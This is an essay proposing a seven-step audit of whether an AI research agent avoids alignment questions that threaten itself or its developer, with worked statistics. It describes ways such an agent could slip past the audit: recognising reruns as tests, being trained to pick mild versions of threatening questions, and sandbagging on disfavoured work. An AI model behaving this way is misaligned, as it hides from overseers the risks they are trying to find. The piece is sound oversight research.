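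Companies can also influence a research agenda indirectly. Petticrew and colleagues cite a review which found that industry-funded patient groups tended to take positions that favoured the sponsor, and they warn that such funding is often undisclosed. A priority-setting partnership could therefore refuse all commercial money and still hear a company's preferences from a patient group.

### Looking for gaps when using the evidence

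Petticrew and colleagues also advise people who review research to look for missing questions. Their example is a review of drinking among sexual and gender minorities, which was funded by a charity that the alcohol industry funds. The review covered how common drinking is in these groups, how it changes over people's lives and what might reduce it. It left out what drives the drinking, although there is a growing body of research on how the industry markets alcohol to these communities.

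Advising reviewers to point out gaps in the existing studies is one of the few late-stage remedies that address agenda bias directly. A reviewer who does this can stop readers from mistaking those studies for full coverage, and might persuade a funder to fill the gap. But the advice came from informal agreement among Petticrew and colleagues rather than from a test, so it isn't known how many gaps reviewers would find by following it.

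### What researchers have tested

*Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, a review in *Research Integrity and Peer Review*, concludes that there is little to no research on remedies other than disclosure. It found 81 papers containing 116 analyses. Ninety-one of the analyses examined whether journals and other institutions had disclosure or similar policies, whether authors complied, or whether their statements matched other records. Only 16 of the 81 papers assessed a policy's effects.

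That conclusion is probably too strong for remedies aimed at the research question. The reviewers searched one database for papers that mentioned conflicts of interest or similar terms, so they would easily have missed an evaluation of a priority-setting partnership that never used those words. They also excluded research on food, alcohol and tobacco, where refusing a sponsor's money is especially debated. But a wider search wouldn't have found much rigorous evidence on the partnerships, since Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of the partnerships' results by 2020.

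Researchers have tested reporting rules more thoroughly than remedies for the agenda, but the experiments on disclosure mostly found that it made little difference. There is stronger evidence that registration makes results more honest, but not that it changes the questions. Public funding and the children's emergency network provide better signs that the questions themselves can change, though neither has a proper comparison group.

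For priority-setting, researchers could build such a group from existing records. Partnerships publish their shortlists as well as their top tens, so each one has 10 to 20 questions that patients and clinicians also valued but didn't select. If funders later supported the top ten much more often than the rest, and the two sets were otherwise similar, the list would be a likely cause.

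## How to audit an AI-chosen agenda

An auditor can adapt most of the remedies for sponsored science to an AI agent that chooses research questions. The auditor can also have the agent repeat the same choice many times with one detail changed, which nobody could do with a company. The audit described here has seven steps, and people have tried only some of them.

| Step | Remedy it adapts | What people have tried |
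|---|---|---|
| Draw up an independent list of the questions the field needs answered | Priority-setting by patients and clinicians | Lists of alignment research exist, but for funders and newcomers |
| Keep a register of the questions considered and rejected, with reasons | Trial registration | A research system outside alignment has done this |
| Tag the threatening questions without knowing what the agent picked | Disclosure, and blinding in trials | Models have tagged papers by topic, not by threat |
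| Compare how often the agent picks threatening questions and others | Comparing studies by funder | Common in medicine, a proposal for agents |
| Repeat the choice with one detail changed | None | Tried on models' answers, not on their agendas |
| Have people or another model family choose as well | The independent committee of a pooled fund | Models have criticised an agent's shortlist |
| Reserve computing for questions the agent didn't pick | Public funding and compulsory levies | Apparently only a proposal |

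The steps use an invented example. A research agent picks 50 alignment questions from a list of 200, and an auditor wants to know whether it avoided the threatening ones.

### A list of what the field needs

A coverage map is a list of the questions a field needs to answer, written by someone who has no part in choosing among them. The auditor needs one because the agent's log won't show questions the agent never considered. The auditor should finish the map before seeing the agent's choices, and shouldn't ask the same model for ideas, because its suggestions would probably leave out the same questions.

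The British partnerships of patients and clinicians started by asking people what they needed to know. AI research is often what *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls "technology-push": researchers have a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it, while hard problems with little data go untouched. A coverage map for alignment should start with what people would need to know before they trusted a model, whether or not an agent could find it out.

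An auditor can start with the "shallow review" of technical AI safety that the research group Arb Research publishes each year. The 2025 edition arranges about 800 links by research agenda. Many entries explain how the work is supposed to help and which long-standing problem it addresses, such as the risk that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. The auditor could regroup the agendas by problem and count how many address each one.

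The reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. They left out security, misuse and policy, and they admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. The auditor is looking for this same bias in the agent. The review also mostly records what people are working on, so comparing an agent's agenda with it wouldn't reveal omissions that the agent copied from human researchers.

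Counts of published work have the same limit in other fields. To measure the agenda of biomedicine, Testoni and colleagues extracted the 500 most frequent multi-word terms from their 95,415 articles, cut the list to 320 and sorted these by topic. They showed that research on drugs outweighed research on the social and environmental causes of disease. But this method can't detect a topic that nobody writes about, because such a topic produces no frequent terms.

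The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a map that comes closer to a list of needs. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* begins with two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. It then lists questions for each academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, for example, covers how training shapes what a model does in new situations, since a model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. An auditor would have to break an area that broad into questions an agent could pick or reject.

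This map is uneven too. UK AISI warns that some areas have more detail because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more, so an auditor shouldn't treat the number of entries as a measure of importance. Hilton (2025) writes in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that the fund also deliberately focused on areas it thinks the safety community underrates. The map therefore shows neglected work better than it shows the rest of the field. Arb Research's review has the opposite strength, so the two are more useful together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) could fill some of the remaining gaps because it has a chapter on assessing risk, with headings that range from audit techniques to loss of control.

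Developers also publish lists of research directions. Anthropic's alignment team describes its *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* as a "tasting menu" and not a comprehensive list. It can't serve as the independent map for an audit of Claude, because Claude's developer wrote it. Auditors could still use it to check whether Anthropic's agents keep passing over directions that its staff recommended.

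In the example, the auditor combines several maps with the questions the agent came up with and arrives at 200 candidates.

### A register of rejected questions

In a register of questions, the agent records every question it considers, and why it picked or rejected each one, before it runs any experiments. This applies the idea of trial registration one stage earlier, to the choice of question rather than the main outcome.

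Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a system that does much of this, though for societal problems rather than alignment. A coding agent must write at least twelve candidate questions, put each through six checks, and score each on seven scales with a one-line reason for every score. It may revise a score later but must keep the original. It saves these records before it starts the experiments that depend on them. Five consecutive runs produced 77 candidates and the reasons for discarding many of them.

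A register like this can expose a rule that skews a whole agenda. Under one of Fujimura's checks, the agent must revise or discard a question if nobody could compare the AI's judgements in it with public ground truth. This is sensible for a single paper, but an alignment laboratory that applied it to every question would lose much of the research that has no benchmark, and the auditor would see the same reason for rejection repeatedly.

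The instructions belong in the register too, because small changes in them may have large effects. During development, Fujimura told the agent that its readers would be future autonomous research agents. In the next two runs, 31 of Claude Opus 5.5's 37 candidates were about the behaviour of AI models or about research practice. After Fujimura changed the readers to ordinary researchers and practitioners, a GPT model wrote no such candidates, compared with four in its previous run. In another run, 7 of 15 candidates were about storage, compression and similar matters, which matched the limits the instructions had placed on that run. Fujimura cautions that these were not controlled comparisons, since other parts of the system also changed. An auditor who found a skew would still want to check whether a sentence in the instructions had caused it before attributing it to the model.

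An auditor should be somewhat suspicious of the agent's stated reasons. In Fujimura's system the checks and scores are the agent's own judgements, and nothing enforces them. But an auditor can test the reasons for consistency. If the agent rejects threatening questions as "too hard to measure" while picking others that are just as hard to measure, the stated reason can't be the whole explanation.

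*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that the register also name a researcher for each question pursued. That person would answer for the question, have reasons for it that they can state, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. The paper recommends this because nobody can observe whether a person truly "chose" a question that an AI ranked first. An auditor can interview the named researcher, although someone who approves 50 proposals in an afternoon won't be able to say much about why they approved each one.

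### Tagging the threatening questions

Next, at least two people go through the 200 questions and tag those that threaten the model choosing the agenda or its developer. They use a separate tag for each, since the two kinds of threat would leave different gaps in the agenda. They also note whether each question has a usable measure, such as a benchmark.

The taggers must not know which questions the agent picked. Someone who knows that the agent rejected a question may start to see a threat in it, and the tags would then create the pattern the audit is supposed to detect.

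Critics can fairly object that these tags are judgements. A recent project that tagged research papers gives an idea of how far such judgements vary. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by topic, and then had a model from another family repeat part of the work. The usual measure of agreement between two taggers is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

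which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models agreed well on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research at all (98% agreement, kappa 0.89). They agreed much less on whether that concern was central to the paper (85%, kappa 0.46). Whether a question threatens a model seems closer to the second kind of judgement.

The definition of safety research can affect an audit more than labelling mistakes do. Silva compared the results with those of another team, which had counted work on general robustness as safety research. Silva's first screening labelled as safety only 27% of 1,882 papers that the other team had given that label. Neither team was wrong, but an auditor who used one definition for the agent and another for its human colleagues would find a large difference that came only from the definitions.

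Random tagging errors usually make a bias look smaller. In the example, the agent picks 12.5% of the threatening questions and 33.3% of the others. If the taggers mistagged a random 10% of the questions, those rates would appear as about 15.5% and 31.9%. So if the tagging was blind, an auditor who finds a gap despite sloppy tagging has good reason to take it seriously.

### Comparing the selection rates

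The taggers mark 80 of the 200 questions as threatening, and the agent's 50 picks include 10 of them. If the agent had ignored the threat, it would have picked about

$$50 \times \frac{80}{200} = 20,$$

so it has fallen short by 10. Random choices would produce a shortfall this large roughly once in a thousand tries.

This result alone does not show that the agent is protecting itself, because the threatening questions are also harder to measure. Only 20 of the 80 have a usable measure, compared with 90 of the 120 others. An agent that chose questions only for a score it could improve would avoid those without a measure, whatever their subject. The auditor should therefore make the comparison separately for questions with and without a usable measure.

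| | Threatening questions picked | Other questions picked | Threatening picks expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable measure | 7 of 20 (35%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 7.8 |
| No usable measure | 3 of 60 (5%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 4.7 |
| Total | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) | 12.5 |

The expected numbers come from applying the same reasoning within each row. The agent picked 43 measurable questions, and 20 of the 110 on the list were threatening. It picked 7 of the others, of which 60 out of 90 were threatening. Together that gives

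$$43 \times \frac{20}{110} + 7 \times \frac{60}{90} \approx 7.8 + 4.7 = 12.5.$$

The shortfall drops from 10 to about 2.5. An agent that chose at random within each row would fall at least that far short about one time in five, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of anything. Most of the original gap came from a preference for measurable questions.

This removes most of the suspicion about the agent, but the agent has still not studied 57 of the 60 threatening questions that lack a usable measure.

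Splitting the questions by how easy they are to measure can also hide bias. Sometimes a question has no usable measure because an interested party kept anyone from developing one, as may have happened with the test for foods that cause tooth decay. An auditor who compared only equally measurable questions might have found nothing wrong there. If the agent or its developer has also been deciding which benchmarks to build, the auditor should examine those decisions separately and report the shortfall both with and without the split.

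A developer that knows about this comparison could also train its agent to pass it. The agent could pick 20 threatening questions in their mildest form, such as whether the model lies about the weather. Taggers can make this harder by rating how bad a plausible answer could be instead of marking each question yes or no.

### What counts as a normal agenda

The expected 12.5 is right only if all the questions in a row are equally worth studying, and they rarely are. An auditor could instead compare the agent with human researchers, but their agendas are also lopsided and change over time.

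In a count from November 2026, Silva found 34 papers on AI safety at the ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The share on agent foundations, which is theoretical work on what goals and agency are, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Silva flags the 2020 shares as unstable because there were so few papers, and two more or fewer on agent foundations would have moved its share by about six percentage points. The shares correspond to six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so the drop came from growth in the rest of the field. An agent that devoted 0.6% of its agenda to the subject would seem normal compared with the field in 2025, but strangely averse to theory compared with the field in 2020.

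Human researchers have also left some threatening topics almost untouched, at least at these conferences. Over the six years, 28 of 2,182 papers were about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned). About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. These figures cover only the main conference tracks, and more work on these topics may appear in preprints and company reports. Even so, an agent could nearly ignore all four topics and still match the human record at these conferences. Matching people is therefore a low standard, and comparing the agent's agenda with the coverage map is a better way to find what is missing.

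More than one community has to draw the map, though. Silva mainly argues that the field's usual definition of safety leaves out harm to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study counted most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety. But the result also illustrates how a map can fail when everyone who draws it shares one idea of safety, because they won't count a question outside that idea as missing.

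### Repeating the choice with another name

In a counterfactual rerun, an auditor has the agent repeat its choice many times with one detail changed, to see whether that detail drives the choice. The auditor can do this in an afternoon, whereas nobody could have had the Sugar Research Foundation plan its 1967 projects again as if it represented a different industry.

In the example, the auditor tells the agent in half of the runs that the 200 questions are about its own developer's model. In the other half, the prompt names a rival's model and is otherwise identical. The auditor then compares the share of threatening questions among the agent's choices in the two sets of runs. Questions tagged as threatening in the first version must keep that tag in the second. A question about hidden goals no longer threatens the agent when it concerns a rival's model, and the comparison tests whether the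 agent is then keener to study it.

The number of runs matters a great deal. If the agent's choices varied as much as random ones would within each row of the table, the number of threatening picks would have a standard deviation of about 2.3. The difference between the averages of $R$ runs with each name would then have a standard error of

$$2.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}.$$

Suppose the agent picks an average of 10 threatening questions when given its own developer's name and 12 when given the rival's. With one run per name, the standard error is about 3.3, so a difference of 2 could easily be chance. With 100 runs per name, the standard error falls to about 0.33, and the same difference is very unlikely to be chance. The auditor could then conclude that most of the unexplained shortfall of 2.5 depended on the name.

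Access to the models also has to be the same in both versions. An agent may reasonably prefer to study its own developer's model if it can look inside that model but not the rival's. The auditor can remove this difference by stating that the laboratory has full access to both models.

Researchers have already run experiments of this type on models' answers. Betley and colleagues, for example, swapped company names in forecasting questions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) ran a related test on data analysis, giving agents opposing beliefs and having them study the same question with the same data in each of four fields, from political science to biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, because their assigned beliefs affected which analyses they tried and then led them to prefer the ones that fitted. An auditor of an agenda should therefore compare the questions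 the agent considered under each name as well as the ones it picked.

Good records make the comparison between runs more precise. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), which audits how agents select evidence, describes an experiment that saves the agent's state just before the change and reuses the same random numbers afterwards, so that two runs differ only because of the change. The experiment also logs the probability of every candidate at each search round. For a research agenda, such logs would let an auditor distinguish a question that was nearly chosen from one that had little or no chance of being chosen.

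A rerun can still miss a bias. The agent may recognise the test, especially if it sees the same list with an unlikely developer's name on it, and choose more carefully than usual. The rerun also won't reveal a preference unrelated to the name. An agent that is biased against all research on making models easier to retrain will avoid it under every name, so the two averages will match. The auditor can vary other details, such as whether the study would lead to retraining, but has to think of them first.

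If the name turns out to matter, the laboratory can try hiding it. In Betley and colleagues' grading task, OpenAI's agent lost its bias towards certain labels only when the researchers told it exactly which two columns to load. Hiding the name will be harder for alignment questions, because an agent can often work out which model it is about to study.

### A second chooser

The auditor can also give all 200 questions to a second chooser, either a panel of people or a model from another developer, which picks its own 50 without seeing the agent's picks. The most useful questions to examine are those the second chooser picked and the agent rejected. There may be only a couple of dozen of these, and the register records the agent's reason for rejecting each one.

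Fujimura's system gives the agent a limited second opinion. The agent sends its five best questions, without their scores, to a critic, which is another model from the same developer. In every run, the critic's feedback changed the agent's comparisons and measurements. However, the agent is not allowed to adopt or drop a question because the critic ranked it differently or suggested another topic. A model from a different developer reviews the study only after the agent has written a draft. This arrangement improves the chosen question but offers little help in reconsidering the ones the agent left out.

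Two choosers can also help estimate how many questions both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the agent comes up with 40 questions by itself, a second chooser comes up with 30, and 24 are on both lists. The agent has found 24 of the second chooser's 30, or 80%. If it has found 80% of all the questions, the total is

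$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

The two lists contain 46 different questions between them, so about four are still missing.

This estimate works only if the two choosers choose independently. If they tend to come up with the same ideas, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low. With 28 questions in common, the formula gives a total of about 43. The two lists already contain 42, so the field would look almost completely covered. Since models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes in science, the auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum.

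Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second chooser. In two of Fujimura's development runs, the same GPT model wrote 15 candidates each time under nearly the same instructions about the area. Seven pairs matched, though neither run could see the other. Switching to a different model family added some variety, but perhaps not the kind an auditor needs. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the GPT model under the same instructions on where to look, 14 of its 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, which the GPT model's candidates had not. Both models still wrote almost entirely about societal problems, as the instructions had suggested. If the instructions cause the blind spot, the second chooser needs different ones, and a panel of people should probably write them.

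### Computing for the questions left out

None of the steps so far ensures that neglected questions get studied. To do that, a laboratory can reserve some of its computing power for questions the agent didn't pick, much as governments pay for trials that companies avoid. It should fix the share in advance so that nobody can cut it when the results are unwelcome.

Drawing the questions at random has an extra advantage, because it shows whether the skipped questions hide more trouble than the others. In the example, the agent left out 150 questions, and 70 of them were threatening. Suppose the laboratory studies ten of the 150, drawn at random, and that each study would reveal a failure if there was one. If the skipped questions were as dangerous as the worst ones in the opening example, with a 40% chance of a failure behind each, the chance that all ten would come back clean is

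$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. Ten clean results would therefore be strong evidence against that possibility. They would say much less about a smaller risk, since ten questions with a 10% chance each would all come back clean 35% of the time. A random draw would also include only about five threatening questions, so a laboratory that mainly wants to fill the gap should draw most of them from that group.

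The agent shouldn't make the draw, because models tend to steer supposedly random choices towards options they prefer. When Betley and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a virtual coin, this bias shrank a lot but did not disappear, because heads and tails leave less room for interpretation than a clock reading. Having a person run an ordinary random number generator avoids the problem.

The laboratory may also be wise to have people or another model study the reserved questions, or at least repeat some of the agent's work on them. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. An agent that had passed over a question might likewise put little effort into studying it and report that it found nothing. Questions without a usable measure will often produce unclear results whoever studies them, so the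 laboratory shouldn't judge the reserved share by how many clear findings it produces.

### The auditors' interests and time

Auditors have funders of their own. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for Arb Research's review and also funds many of the agendas in it. The Alignment Project's backers include companies. Even Silva's count, which is independent of any developer, used a list of safety topics that drew partly on Anthropic's recommendations. An audit of Claude that relied on those categories would depend partly on what Anthropic counts as alignment research.

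Every auditor will have interests, so it makes sense to have several whose interests differ and to let others check their work. An auditor can publish the map, the tags and the register, and a critic who disagrees with a tag can change it and recalculate the shortfall in minutes. A developer may have good reasons to keep some questions secret, such as those that describe a weakness in a released model, but it could still publish the totals and show the full list to an outside auditor. The developer shouldn't choose the taggers, just as the carmakers who helped fund the Health Effects Institute had no vote on its projects.

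Audits also take time from the few people who understand alignment. If a tagger needs three minutes for each question, two taggers need 20 hours in total to tag the same list of 200. That is reasonable for an agenda that will guide a laboratory for months. But agents also make many small choices every day within a topic, such as which behaviours to test for, and an auditor could only sample a few of these.

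Models could do much of the tagging, as they did for Silva, but a model from the same family as the agent may apply the same standard for what is threatening. Using a different family and having people check the disagreements would reduce the risk. Checking disagreements wouldn't catch mistakes that both models make, so people should also tag a random sample from scratch.

A laboratory that can't afford the whole audit could begin with the register, since an agent can produce it at almost no cost and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. The reserved computing costs more, but it could uncover a failure even if the map is incomplete, the tags are poor and the agent has recognized every rerun as a test.
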